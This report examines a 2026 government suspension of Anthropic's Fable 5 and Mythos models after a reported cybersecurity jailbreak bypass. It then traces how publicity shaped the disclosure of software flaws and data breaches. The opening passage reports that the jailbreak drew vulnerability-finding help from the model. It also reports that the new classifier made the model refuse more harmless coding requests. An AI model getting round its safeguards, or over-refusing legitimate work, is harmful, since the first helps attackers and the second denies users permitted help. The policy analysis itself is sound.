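The bypass seems to have triggered the order but not to have been a sufficient reason for it. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, but the government didn't restrict it. An official told Axios this was because no other model on the market was as powerful as Mythos. That is a reason to worry about the model, but it makes the particular bypass less important. If Anthropic had been on better terms with the government, the government might well have asked it to fix the bypass and given it a few weeks to do so.

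### How the models came back

By Sunday, June 14, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks. Two days later the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan, with officials reportedly demanding guardrails that nobody could bypass. Mowshowitz had anticipated this problem over the first weekend. He thought Anthropic could quickly block one technique, even if doing so was pointless, but that no company could promise there would never be another.

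Relations improved after Trump met Amodei at the G7 summit in France. When Axios asked whether Anthropic was a threat, Trump answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe", according to a summary of the interview on the blog The Config Pig (*The Fable 5 Thaw*). On June 26 Lutnick let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was still under the original restrictions.

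The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other conditions, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. In effect, the government settled for a fix for the reported bypass and a promise of cooperation. This was much closer to Sacks's first request than to a demand for perfect guardrails.

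### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but on the available evidence it is a narrow fix, because Anthropic has published no independent results for variants of the technique. CAISI tested the new safeguards, which counts in their favour, but the public heard its praise through Anthropic, without any numbers.

The fix also looks a little like security theatre if Anthropic is right that the bypass added little danger. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and other models could identify the same flaws. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may not always help, but if attackers can get the same result from it, the classifier can't have hindered them much. The classifier's main benefit may have been to reassure the government. If officials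 were right that the bypass gave access to much greater abilities, the classifier did more good, but it would also be more important to know how it handles variants of the bypass.

Anthropic openly said the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that she had predicted exactly this, and Anthropic's admission supports her. Launch-week users had already mocked Fable 5 for refusing too much before the government's intervention made it refuse more.

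Moussouris also argued that every American developer was now under pressure to block more than necessary to avoid a similar order. She gave no examples of filters that had become stricter, but there were signs that developers were under pressure over releases. On June 26 another developer, which Mayer Brown didn't name, released new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate.

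Anthropic's other changes were about how to handle the next bypass. It began drafting the shared severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale doesn't by itself make any model harder to bypass, but it could help a safety team work on the worst problems first. It would also give Anthropic an agreed way to tell officials that a bypass is minor, which it needed and didn't have on June 12.

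At about the same time, a public programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 opened, and Anthropic said it would create a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. These steps are the clearest evidence that Anthropic did not respond with secrecy, because a company that only wanted to hear less bad news would probably not invite more of it. Anthropic also had a selfish reason, however, to want researchers to bring their findings to it before contacting the White House.

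Finally, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. Earlier access could lead to stronger safeguards if government testers find weaknesses before release. But the government had already helped test Fable 5 before its launch and, according to Anthropic, did not object to the release, so earlier access alone might not have prevented the crisis. The promises will give officials more information, but the public will learn only what Anthropic or the government decides to publish.

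*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Ben Murphy, a policy researcher who feared that the order would make AI companies less open with the government. Anthropic became more open, at least formally. It had little choice, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) noted that investors would worry about a government that could switch off its products at any time. A company that the government hasn't yet noticed might respond to the case by sharing less.

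### What the coverage did

Reporters treated the suspension mainly as a story about politics and power. The Atlantic's headline described a White House "war" against Anthropic. Fox Business led with the official complaint of "recklessness". Axios led one story with personality clashes. Another Axios story, *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), led with the financial risk to American AI companies. Nolan collected reactions from French and British politicians who thought their countries had become too dependent on American AI.

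In most jailbreak stories an easy method makes the company look foolish, but here it mostly made the government look foolish, because readers learned that officials had restricted a major product over a request programmers make every day. Kahn's headline reduced the affair to "three little words". Moussouris joked about printing the request on a T-shirt labeled a munition, as campaigners had done with encryption code in the 1990s.

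This framing helped Anthropic's case and largely reflected what Moussouris had found in the report. But it encouraged readers to assume that an easy method must be harmless, when the technical argument was about what Fable 5 could do for an attacker that other models couldn't.

Some details also changed as they passed between outlets. Nolan wrote that, according to Semafor, officials suspected a China-linked group had used the bypass Amazon discovered. Albergotti's Semafor article links the group only to Mythos and doesn't mention any use of Amazon's bypass.

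There is little sign that press coverage brought the models back. The open letter and the harshest criticism of the order came out within days, but the talks were at an impasse on June 16, and Fable 5 stayed offline for another two weeks. The lawsuit and the criticism from experts, investors and foreign politicians may have made the government more eager to settle, but none of the officials involved has said so.

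Publicity may have made the talks harder. Axios reported that after the shutdown, officials resented Anthropic's public dismissal of Amazon's report and its use of Moussouris, whom they regarded as a "radical Democrat". When the first restrictions eased, Lutnick wrote a letter crediting Anthropic's work with the government (Fortune, 2026). Asked in September whether he trusted Amodei, he said "We trust Anthropic", because "They've done what we asked" (Axios, *Lutnick*, 2026).

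## How did publicity about software flaws change what companies disclose?

In the early 1990s, a company that learned of a security flaw in its software could usually keep quiet about it, even after fixing it. By 2005 the largest software makers were publishing regular lists of flaws and thanking the outsiders who had reported them. Hackers brought about much of this change by publishing flaws themselves and talking to reporters.

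Disclosing a flaw put a different kind of pressure on a company than news coverage did. Hackers usually disclosed flaws on mailing lists that only specialists read, and customers and investors learned about a few of them from newspapers. Most of the research measures the effect of disclosure, so it is only indirect evidence about the effect of news coverage.

### Mailing lists and reporters

After a worm (a program that spreads itself from computer to computer) disabled thousands of machines in 1988, the US government funded a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University called CERT, which took reports of software flaws. Chris Wysopal, a member of the Boston hacker group L0pht, recalled in his *BlueHat 2024 Day 1 Keynote* (2024) that reports to CERT seemed to vanish. By his account, CERT would tell the vendor that nobody else knew about the flaw, so the vendor was in no hurry to fix it.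 If the vendor did fix it, it might not announce the fix, and customers would not know they needed the new version.

In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could describe a software flaw. It became the centre of the full disclosure movement, whose members published flaws at once, whether or not the maker had fixed them. They argued that if one person had found a flaw, somebody else probably had too. An article from USENIX (1999), an association for people who run computer systems, described their view that knowing about an unpatched flaw was better than being exposed to it unknowingly. *From subversives to CEOs*, a history by Goerzen and Coleman, reports that opponents thought publishing flaws helped attackers, and that some called the pressure it put on software makers extortion.

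L0pht published its findings without warning, so Microsoft learned of them from Bugtraq like everyone else. Wysopal says that when vendors heard of a flaw privately, they first asked whether any customers knew about it, then fixed it fairly quickly if many did and did nothing if none did. The New York Times and the Washington Post also covered the group, and in 1998 its members testified to the US Senate about the government's computer security.

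Microsoft got the worst publicity. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that copied the scrambled passwords out of Windows NT, which Microsoft was marketing as more secure than its competitor Unix. Microsoft replied that this was "not a security flaw". That summer some Microsoft employees had dinner in Las Vegas with three of the company's loudest critics. One of the critics, Peiter Zatko of L0pht, thought somebody had forced the employees to come. Microsoft's marketing director for NT also told a trade newspaper that summer that hackers "do a service".

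In 1998 Microsoft's new Security Response Center proposed that L0pht report flaws to it privately. Microsoft would fix them and say when it had done so, and L0pht could then publish everything. Microsoft also began to thank finders by name in its security bulletins. This cost the company almost nothing, but Wysopal says it made a huge difference because people at security firms could persuade their bosses that reporting a flaw was good publicity. Even so, L0pht didn't switch to private reporting until 2000.

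That year Wysopal, writing under his hacker name, Weld Pond, reported in *Do security holes demand full disclosure?* that Microsoft and Lotus were fixing the flaws he discovered in as little as two weeks. Researchers who didn't plan to go public told him they got a very different response. The comparison is informal, and L0pht was famous by then. But the public hadn't yet heard of the flaws in either case, so it suggests that a credible threat to publish could speed up a repair without any news story.

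Most of this history comes from the hackers. The full account, Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats*, draws on archives and dozens of interviews, and the people interviewed have reason to remember themselves as the ones who changed what companies disclose. flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*, a sceptical blog post, credits L0pht with good marketing but argues that it joined an existing debate. The security researcher Wietse Venema, for example, was defending full disclosure in 1992.

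### Deadlines, names and scores

In October 2000 CERT announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after they were reported to it, whether or not the vendor had a patch. The rule gave vendors time to work on a fix but no longer let them wait indefinitely. It also gave CERT a lot of work. One of its staff told NewsFactor Network's *Full Disclosure* that he expected 3,000 new flaws that year, which would take 1,000 hours at just 20 minutes each.

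CERT's rule is a form of coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. In June 2000 the hacker Rain Forest Puppy wrote a policy that finders could send to a vendor with their report, stating what they expected and what they would do in return. Two years later Wysopal and Steve Christey drafted a version that took vendors' views into account and submitted it to the internet's technical standards body, which refused to approve it because it considered the subject too contentious and not really technical.

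The draft also called the process "responsible disclosure", a term Microsoft had recently used while scolding researchers. Many researchers objected because they thought the companies selling faulty software were the ones who should act responsibly, and the neutral term "coordinated disclosure" eventually replaced it.

About half the flaws in about 350 reports from early 2002 were still made public without notice to the vendor, according to an informal count posted to the Full Disclosure mailing list. But vendors and security firms soon agreed on a shared process with a recommended delay of 30 days. Work on an international standard began in 2008. Google now generally publishes the flaws it finds in other companies' products within 90 days of telling them, according to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*.

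People also needed a way to confirm they meant the same flaw. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, launched a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each flaw a number. Log4Shell, for example, is CVE-2021-44228. A vendor can reserve a number while it works on a patch and add the description when the flaw becomes public. Customers can then ask whether a product still contains that exact flaw, which makes it harder for the vendor to give a vague answer. The CVSS severity score, introduced in 2005, runs from 0 to 10 and depends on how easily an attacker can use the flaw and how much damage that would do.

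Shared numbers also let researchers count how many flaws attackers use. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* found signs that attackers had used 473 of the more than 18,000 flaws published in 2019, or under 3%. About 6% of those 473 turned up at more than 1% of organisations. Someone who judged the danger by the number of published flaws would therefore greatly overestimate it.

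### Microsoft after the worms

In 2001 a series of worms, including Code Red and Nimda, spread through Microsoft's products and did enormous damage. Microsoft first responded by asking outsiders to publish less. That October Scott Culp, who managed its Security Response Center, blamed "information anarchy", his term for publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws. Culp wrote in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001) that the people who wrote the worms were criminals, but that the security community had given them "blueprints for building these weapons".

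Large companies and security vendors liked the essay and nearly everyone else panned it, according to The Register's *MS ‘Security Framework’ is another .NET vulnerability* (2001). eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* pointed out that Microsoft had a response centre but no "prevention center". eWeek's *Redmond Should Stop Playing the Blame Game* mentioned that the research firm Gartner had already recommended that businesses look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server, IIS, and observed that it is often cheaper in the short term for a vendor to "spin" a problem than to fix it.

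On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo called "Trustworthy Computing". When the company had to choose between adding features and resolving security issues, he wrote, "we need to choose security". About 7,000 programmers were to stop their normal work that February for security training, according to a USENIX slide citing the New York Times. The Register was unimpressed, saying that Microsoft had needed "years of grinding public humiliation" to make one simple change to its email program. Bruce Schneier congratulated Gates, but *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002) said that Microsoft would have to earn trust through its results.

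The training wasn't enough, so Microsoft hired @stake, a consultancy that its critics at L0pht had joined. Wysopal and others from the firm examined the next version of IIS, which Microsoft had rewritten from scratch. They mapped how data moved through the program and where an attacker might interfere. They also fed it malformed input to see what broke, a method called fuzzing. Both methods can find flaws that nobody has reported, so this work went well beyond patching the flaws that had made the news.

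Microsoft cared about appearances too. Wysopal says that another consultancy, Foundstone, had the job first but lost it because its staff kept wearing polo shirts with the firm's name on them, which made it obvious that outsiders were securing the software. (His own firm got the contract, so he may enjoy telling this story more than Foundstone would.)

For a year or more the results looked poor. The Slammer worm spread widely in January 2003, using a flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier. Later, a Pakistani researcher, Muhammad Faisal Rauf Danka, phoned Microsoft ten times to report a flaw in Passport, its system for logging in to websites, without success, according to OODA Loop's summary of a press report. He posted the flaw to a mailing list, and within days Microsoft had shut Passport down, fixed the flaw and admitted that 200 million accounts had been open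 to hijacking.

Microsoft also had a legal reason to act quickly on Passport. In August 2002 it had settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had exaggerated the system's security. But the settlement was presumably already in place when Danka's calls went unanswered, so his post probably prompted Microsoft to act.

By October 2005 many critics had changed their minds. Roberts reported in *Microsofts Blue Hat Shows Its Serious About Security* (2005) that Microsoft had gone from a "laughingstock" to a leader in secure development. Flaws in Windows had become fewer and harder to find. David Litchfield, who had discovered the hole that Slammer used, compared those that remained to an iceberg floating south, with the bug hunters "scrambling for space". Over 1,200 Microsoft developers had attended the company's latest Blue Hat conference, where hackers demonstrated how they broke its products.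 Marc Maiffret, whose firm often reported serious flaws to Microsoft, thought such events were mostly public relations but agreed that the code had improved.

Netscape offered a bug bounty for its web browser in 1995, but Microsoft did not start paying for reports of flaws until 2013, when it offered up to $100,000 for new ways of defeating Windows's defences. Katie Moussouris, who later examined Amazon's report on Fable 5, helped create Microsoft's programme.

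Microsoft's change had causes besides ridicule. Hackers and reporters had mocked the company for about five years before Gates's memo, and in that time it mostly became politer and quicker at handling reports. The worms of 2001 cost its customers a great deal of money and gave them a reason to leave. The memo mentioned both the September 11 attacks and the year's highly publicised computer attacks. The earlier publicity probably still mattered, because it had made people readier to blame Microsoft for the worms. It had also created a group of specialists whom Microsoft could hire.

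Not every company learned from Microsoft's experience. Researchers told Roberts that Oracle, which had ridiculed Microsoft, now resembled the Microsoft of 1999. Litchfield published an open letter on Bugtraq attacking Oracle for slow, shoddy patches. Oracle's October 2005 update was better, fixing both the reported holes and similar ones elsewhere in the code. It answered some of Litchfield's earlier complaints, so years of public criticism may have helped, but Roberts's article doesn't show what persuaded Oracle.

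### Lawsuits and injunctions

Some employers punished security research well before companies began taking researchers to court. Wysopal describes how Silicon Graphics fired Dan Farmer in the mid-1990s for releasing a program that scanned networks for weaknesses, although businesses now spend billions of dollars on similar products. Randal Schwartz, a contractor at Intel, lost his job and faced felony charges after testing whether users had chosen easily guessed passwords.

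In 2002 Hewlett-Packard threatened a small research group called SnoSoft with legal action under a copyright law after someone connected with the group published code for attacking one of HP's operating systems. HP backed down within days, after researchers and the press criticized the threat.

In the best-known case, in July 2005, Michael Lynn, a researcher at Internet Security Systems (ISS), planned to show at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas that an attacker could take control of Cisco's routers, the machines that direct much of the internet's traffic. Cisco had already patched the flaw he used, but many people had believed that exploiting such a flaw could only crash a router. Cisco and ISS cancelled the talk, and Cisco had the slides torn out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway. The two companies sued him and the conference organisers,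 and a settlement the next day included a permanent injunction that forbade him to discuss the material further.

This failed badly at keeping the subject quiet. Copies of the slides spread online, and a technical talk became an international news story about Cisco tearing up books. Juniper, a Cisco competitor, later hired Lynn.

Boston's transport authority had a similar experience in August 2008, when it persuaded a judge to stop three MIT students from presenting flaws in its fare cards at the DEF CON hacker conference. The organisers had already given out the slides on a disc, and the authority itself had put the students' confidential report into the public court record. Another judge lifted the order ten days later.

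These cases show how legal threats can create publicity, but they're a biased sample because newspapers don't report the threats that work, such as a lawyer's letter that makes a student drop a project. Nobody can count such cases reliably, so the failure of the famous lawsuits doesn't show that legal threats usually fail.

### How much faster do vendors patch?

The best evidence on how quickly vendors release patches comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang. They studied 420 flaws from 2000 to 2003, using records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. Because one flaw can affect several vendors' products, they followed 1,429 pairs of a flaw and a vendor. For each pair, they looked at when the vendor learned of the flaw, when the public did and when a patch came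 out.

They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of finishing on any given day while the flaw was secret, disclosure would raise that to about 2.5%. If those chances stayed constant, the average wait would fall from 100 days to 40. In the real data, instant disclosure brought patches about 35 days sooner.

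This supports what L0pht had been saying, with some limits. People don't choose at random which flaws to publish, so published flaws may differ from secret ones in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The study also measured how quickly a patch appeared, and a vendor in a hurry can release a narrow one. Most importantly, the study counted publication to specialists as disclosure, even if no newspaper covered the flaw.

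Derek Jones's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (The Shape of Code, 2016) reanalysed data that Arora and colleagues had released. Before any adjustment, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer. Jones suggested that people tend to report the worst flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, he estimated that patches took about 35% longer on average when only the vendor knew about the flaw. The difference was about 90% for minor flaws but only 13% for severe ones.

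If that pattern is right, publicity mainly speeds up repairs that vendors would otherwise have put off, and has little effect when they already had good reason to hurry. This is plausible, but the estimates are uncertain. Jones called part of his calculation "hand waving", and the model explained only about 15% of the variation. A revised model explained 23% and raised the average difference from 35% to 63%.

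Jones also seems to have made a mistake somewhere. As he describes his data, the positive result in his model should mean that privately reported flaws got patches sooner on average, but he concludes the opposite. He may have described one variable the wrong way round. The 90% and 13% figures give at best a rough idea that severity might matter.

### When attackers get the code first

Culp objected to the publication of exploit code, a working program that attacks a flaw. Such code gives criminals much more help than a description does. By the late 1990s L0pht had also stopped publishing exploit code for unpatched flaws because it thought this made attacks too easy. Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned the Cyentia Institute to test the effects of publishing exploit code.

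Among the 473 flaws from 2019, attacks came an average of 47 days earlier when exploit code appeared before the patch. Help Net Security reported that releasing the code early did not create "a sense of urgency among companies". The companies here were users of the software, and the study measured how fast they installed patches, so it doesn't contradict Arora and colleagues, who measured how fast vendors wrote them.

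Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* repeated the comparison using flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and patching records from nearly 500 organisations. When the exploit code came out before the patch, attacks came 98 days earlier than when the patch came first, and organisations took an average of 63 days to fix the flaw instead of 53.

Cyentia's analysts checked whether early exploit code merely helped security products detect attacks that were already happening. If so, detections should have jumped as soon as the products received the patterns they needed to recognise each attack, but less than 0.2% of all detected activity fell on the first day. The patterns also tended to arrive later when the exploit code had come out before the patch.

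The analysts concluded that publishing exploit code before a patch harms defenders. That is probably true, but the size of the effect is uncertain, because a researcher may publish early when the vendor has ignored the report or criminals are already using the flaw. Such flaws might have harmed defenders even if the code had not been published early. *Volume 7* also goes too far when it suggests that early code doesn't make vendors release patches faster, because it reports no measurement of this.

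Coordinated disclosure avoids much of this harm and still gives the vendor a deadline. In Kenna Security's first sample, over 80% of the exploited flaws had a patch by the time they were publicly described, whereas in 1993 a customer might never have learned that a flaw existed.

### What the news adds

No study seems to have tested whether vendors patch faster when newspapers cover a flaw than when only specialists know about it. The closest evidence concerns share prices. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, examined 146 announcements about 18 companies between January 1999 and May 2004. For each one, they compared the day's change in the company's share price with the change they predicted from the market's movement.

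On average, the shares did 0.63% worse than predicted on the day of the announcement, a loss of about $0.86 billion in market value. A loss of that size would be a strong incentive to write safer software if it lasted. But the result was no longer statistically significant over periods of three days or more, so the shares may have recovered quickly. Microsoft accounted for nearly half the announcements, and its average fall of 0.28% could have been due to chance.

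Telang and Wattal also compared how share prices reacted depending on who reported the flaw first. Shares fell 0.98% when the popular press did, and 0.47% when CERT or the technology site News.com did. The extra effect of the press was no longer significant (p = 0.27) after they controlled for severity, the availability of a patch and other factors. Newspapers may have picked the worse flaws, or the sample may have been too small to show a real effect.

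Having a patch ready had a clearer effect. With the same adjustments, companies that had one lost 0.83 percentage points less. (The paper gives both 24% and 76% as the share of announcements that came with a patch, but only 76% fits the overall average.) This gives vendors a reason to fix a flaw before the news comes out, and to want whoever finds it to keep quiet until a patch is ready. Rivals have the opposite interest, and Telang and Wattal cite a newspaper report that ISS announced a flaw in its competitor Check Point's firewall on the day Check Point usually held its annual investor conference.

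They found that investors didn't clearly punish a company more when an outsider discovered the flaw than when the company found it itself. They concluded that a vendor might do better to quietly fix the flaw in a general update and announce the fix only if someone else published the flaw. Bugtraq's members had complained about much the same secrecy ten years earlier. It's also risky for customers, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what changed, while customers who don't know about the flaw may put off the update.

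Laws can influence how vendors handle software flaws in a way that investors apparently don't. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, found that vendors patched flaws faster when under pressure from legislation.

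## How did publicity about data breaches change what companies disclose?

A data breach is a loss that has already happened, such as the theft of customers' names and card numbers, whereas a software flaw is only a weakness. Often only the company and the thieves know about a breach at first, and both may want to keep it quiet. Customers can't complain about a theft they haven't heard of, so a mailing list like Bugtraq could do little about breaches. Companies began to reveal breaches routinely only when laws required it, and one heavily reported case helped persuade most American states to pass such laws.

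### California and ChoicePoint

In spring 2002 a hacker got into the payroll records of about 265,000 California state employees, and the state took weeks to tell them. California then passed the first breach notification law, which took effect in July 2003. It required businesses and state agencies to tell Californians promptly if someone had acquired their unencrypted personal data. According to *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011), the law was meant to help people protect themselves after a breach and to give organisations a reason to improve their security by making them admit breaches.

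ChoicePoint, a company in Georgia that sold personal information, discovered in 2004 that criminals posing as small businesses had opened accounts and bought people's records. In February 2005 it wrote to about 35,000 Californians, because only California required companies to notify victims. Reporters and the attorneys general of dozens of states asked about victims in other states, and within days ChoicePoint agreed to notify about 110,000 more people. It then emerged that identity thieves had bought records from the company in much the same way a few years earlier, before California's law took effect, and that ChoicePoint had not told those victims.

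ChoicePoint therefore said nothing when it had no duty to disclose, told only Californians when the law covered only them, and told the rest under public pressure. It's impossible to tell from this case how much influence the press had and how much the attorneys general had. But neither could have pressured ChoicePoint over this breach if California's law hadn't forced it to send the first letters.

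Congress held at least four hearings on breaches in 2005, and in January 2006 ChoicePoint agreed to pay $15 million to settle FTC charges. Congress didn't pass a general breach notification law, but 45 states had passed one by the end of 2009. The customer's home state determines which law applies, so a shop in Oregon that loses a Californian's data must follow California's rules.

The laws differed a lot in strictness. At least 25 states required a notice whenever an unauthorised person had probably acquired the data, while others required one only if harm was likely. The maximum civil penalty was $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida, and many states didn't specify one.

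### Did the laws reduce identity theft?

Romanosky and colleagues estimated that notification laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by an average of 6.1%. They couldn't measure success by counting reported breaches, because the laws make companies report breaches they would otherwise have hidden, so the count can rise even while security improves.

Instead, they used identity theft complaints that victims filed with the FTC from 2002 to 2009, grouped by state and six-month period. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could compare the change in complaints after a state passed a law with the change over the same period in states that had none. This controls for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends.

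The effect on identity theft as a whole was probably much smaller, since thieves also get people's details from stolen post and rubbish bins. If breaches caused 35% of identity thefts, the highest share the researchers cite, a 6.1% reduction in those thefts would reduce the total by about 2%. Schneier gave the same 2% figure in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, based on an earlier version of the study that used data up to 2007, and described the result as "not so much".

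The complaints are imperfect evidence, because many victims never report the crime and most don't know how the thief got their details. If notification letters encouraged more victims to complain, the study would understate the benefit. The estimate also combines the effect of customers protecting themselves with any effect of companies improving their security, so it isn't clear how much companies changed.

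Later research hasn't resolved the question. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) called the laws' effectiveness "far from settled". In an abstract published by the consumer group Public Citizen, the legal scholar Aniket Kesari argues that researchers have wrongly treated the laws as if they all did the same thing. All 50 states now have such a law, but the laws differ in whether companies must also tell regulators and in who can enforce them, so an average effect across all states could hide a few laws that work well.

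### The attacks that companies hid

Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne studied cyberattacks on publicly traded companies between 2010 and 2015. They compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that companies kept quiet about until outsiders discovered them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), the researchers' own summary, gives the average changes in share value.

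| How investors learned of the attack | After three days | After a month |
|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed it immediately | −0.3% | −0.72% |
| Outsiders discovered it | −1.5% | −3.56% |

The researchers concluded that companies hide their worst attacks. Investors might also have been punishing the companies for hiding them, which would make the attacks look worse than they were. But this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the hidden attacks were also more severe on a separate index based on factors such as the type of data and the number of records stolen.

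These figures help explain why a company might hide an attack. Suppose a manager cared only about the share price over the next month, and the whole difference between the two falls were a penalty for hiding. Hiding an attack would still have a smaller expected loss than disclosing it if the chance of discovery were below about 20%, because 20% of 3.56% is about 0.72%, the loss from disclosing. If the hidden attacks were instead more severe, disclosing them would have lowered the share price by more than 0.72%, and hiding them would have the smaller expected loss even at a higher risk of discovery.

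The researchers estimated that managers disclosed an attack once investors thought there was about a 40% chance that one had happened. Companies that kept quiet about attacks also tended to have fewer financial analysts following them. Outside scrutiny therefore seems to encourage disclosure, although the study can't include attacks that nobody discovered.

A company that has to announce a breach can still try to avoid attention through its timing. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, examined U.S. breach announcements from 2008 to 2018 and used the Wall Street Journal to measure how busy the news was each day. Companies tended to announce breaches on days when they could expect a lot of other news.

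### Uber's false bug bounty

In November 2016 two hackers told Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, that they had found a serious weakness and taken data from the company. The data covered 57 million riders and drivers and included about 600,000 driving licence numbers. The FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber, and Sullivan had testified to the agency under oath about the company's security ten days before the hackers contacted him.

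Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty program and had them sign NDAs that falsely said they had not taken or stored any data. It didn't tell the FTC or the people whose details the hackers had taken. That December, the hackers tried to extort another company, Lynda.com.

A new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, revealed the breach in November 2017 and fired Sullivan. Uber later paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. In October 2022 a federal jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

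Prosecutors said Sullivan had told a subordinate that they couldn't let the breach get out. The news would also have reached an agency that was already investigating Uber, so he had more to fear than press coverage. His lawyers argued that he had protected the data and that Uber's lawyers were responsible for deciding whether to report the breach.

The conviction is only limited evidence for the power of notification laws, because the jury convicted Sullivan of misleading a federal investigation and concealing a felony, not of failing to notify customers. A security chief whose company isn't under investigation would face less risk from keeping quiet. But the case showed executives that they could personally face prison for concealing a breach, which a fine on the company would not have done.

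The Uber case also shows how a company can use a good disclosure practice to hide a theft. Uber used its bug bounty and nondisclosure agreements to make the theft look like an ordinary report of a flaw.

### Why investigators stopped writing reports

Companies can also comply with notification laws while recording as little as possible about what went wrong. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 69 people who deal with breaches, including 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators and 16 people from the insurance industry.

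When an American company with cyber insurance discovers an attack, it usually calls a hotline that a law firm runs for the insurer. The law firm helps choose an investigator from an approved list and often hires the investigator itself. The company can then argue in court that the findings are confidential because they were part of its legal advice. Without that protection, customers who sue can demand the investigator's report and use it to show that the company was careless.

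Courts don't always accept this argument, so many lawyers prefer that no report exists. One lawyer used to get a written report in about 75% of cases, but went without one in at least 75% after a court ruled that customers could see a report on a breach at the bank Capital One. An investigator said that clients requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Another investigator described a long dispute over whether a report could include the words "the server was vulnerable".

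Few people outside the company learn much from these investigations. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw a technical report in fewer than 5% of claims, although insurers are well placed to work out which defences prevent attacks. A regulator told the researchers that officials asked for reports only half-heartedly, because usually nobody had written one.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, attribute lawyers' dominant role in breach response partly to their supposed ability to keep information about breaches confidential. Companies rely on lawyers for this more because of lawsuits than because of news coverage, but the two are hard to separate, since potential plaintiffs learn from public announcements that they have something to sue over. Notification laws may therefore have led companies to admit more breaches while writing down less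 about their causes.

The interviews are good evidence of what lawyers advise, but they don't show that this advice made companies less secure. Most of the lawyers thought companies were as likely to follow spoken recommendations as written ones. Some investigators disagreed, because security staff can use a written report to argue for a bigger budget.

Woods and colleagues suggest that legislators could give breach investigations special confidentiality. They suggest combining this with a duty to record and share specific evidence, because confidentiality would make it harder for customers to sue a careless company. Another option is for the government to investigate serious breaches itself, as it does with plane crashes.

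### The SEC's four-day rule

State laws mainly serve the people whose data a company has lost. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, wanted investors to hear about serious attacks too. It published guidance in 2011 and 2018, then adopted a binding rule in July 2023. SEC chair Gary Gensler argued that losing millions of files may matter to investors, just as losing "a factory in a fire" may, according to Cooley PubCo, a law firm's blog.

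Under the rule, a company must disclose an attack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. That decision may come long after the company discovers the attack, though the company can't delay it unreasonably. The US attorney general can postpone disclosure if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Companies must also describe each year how they manage the risk of attacks.

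Larger companies had to comply from December 2023. Some initially used the mandatory part of the form, Item 1.05, for attacks they hadn't found to be material. After an SEC official issued a statement on this in May 2024, companies began filing such reports under Item 8.01, which is voluntary, according to Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025). By May 2026, 29 companies had filed under the mandatory item and 50 under the voluntary one, according to a later count by the same law firm, reported by compliancehub.wiki (2026).

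Thousands of companies are subject to the rule, so 29 is a small number. Perhaps few attacks are serious enough to matter to investors, or perhaps companies are reluctant to decide that they are. Fifty companies filed voluntarily, which suggests that the rule also encouraged some to report more than it required. They presumably thought an unnecessary report was safer than being accused of hiding something.

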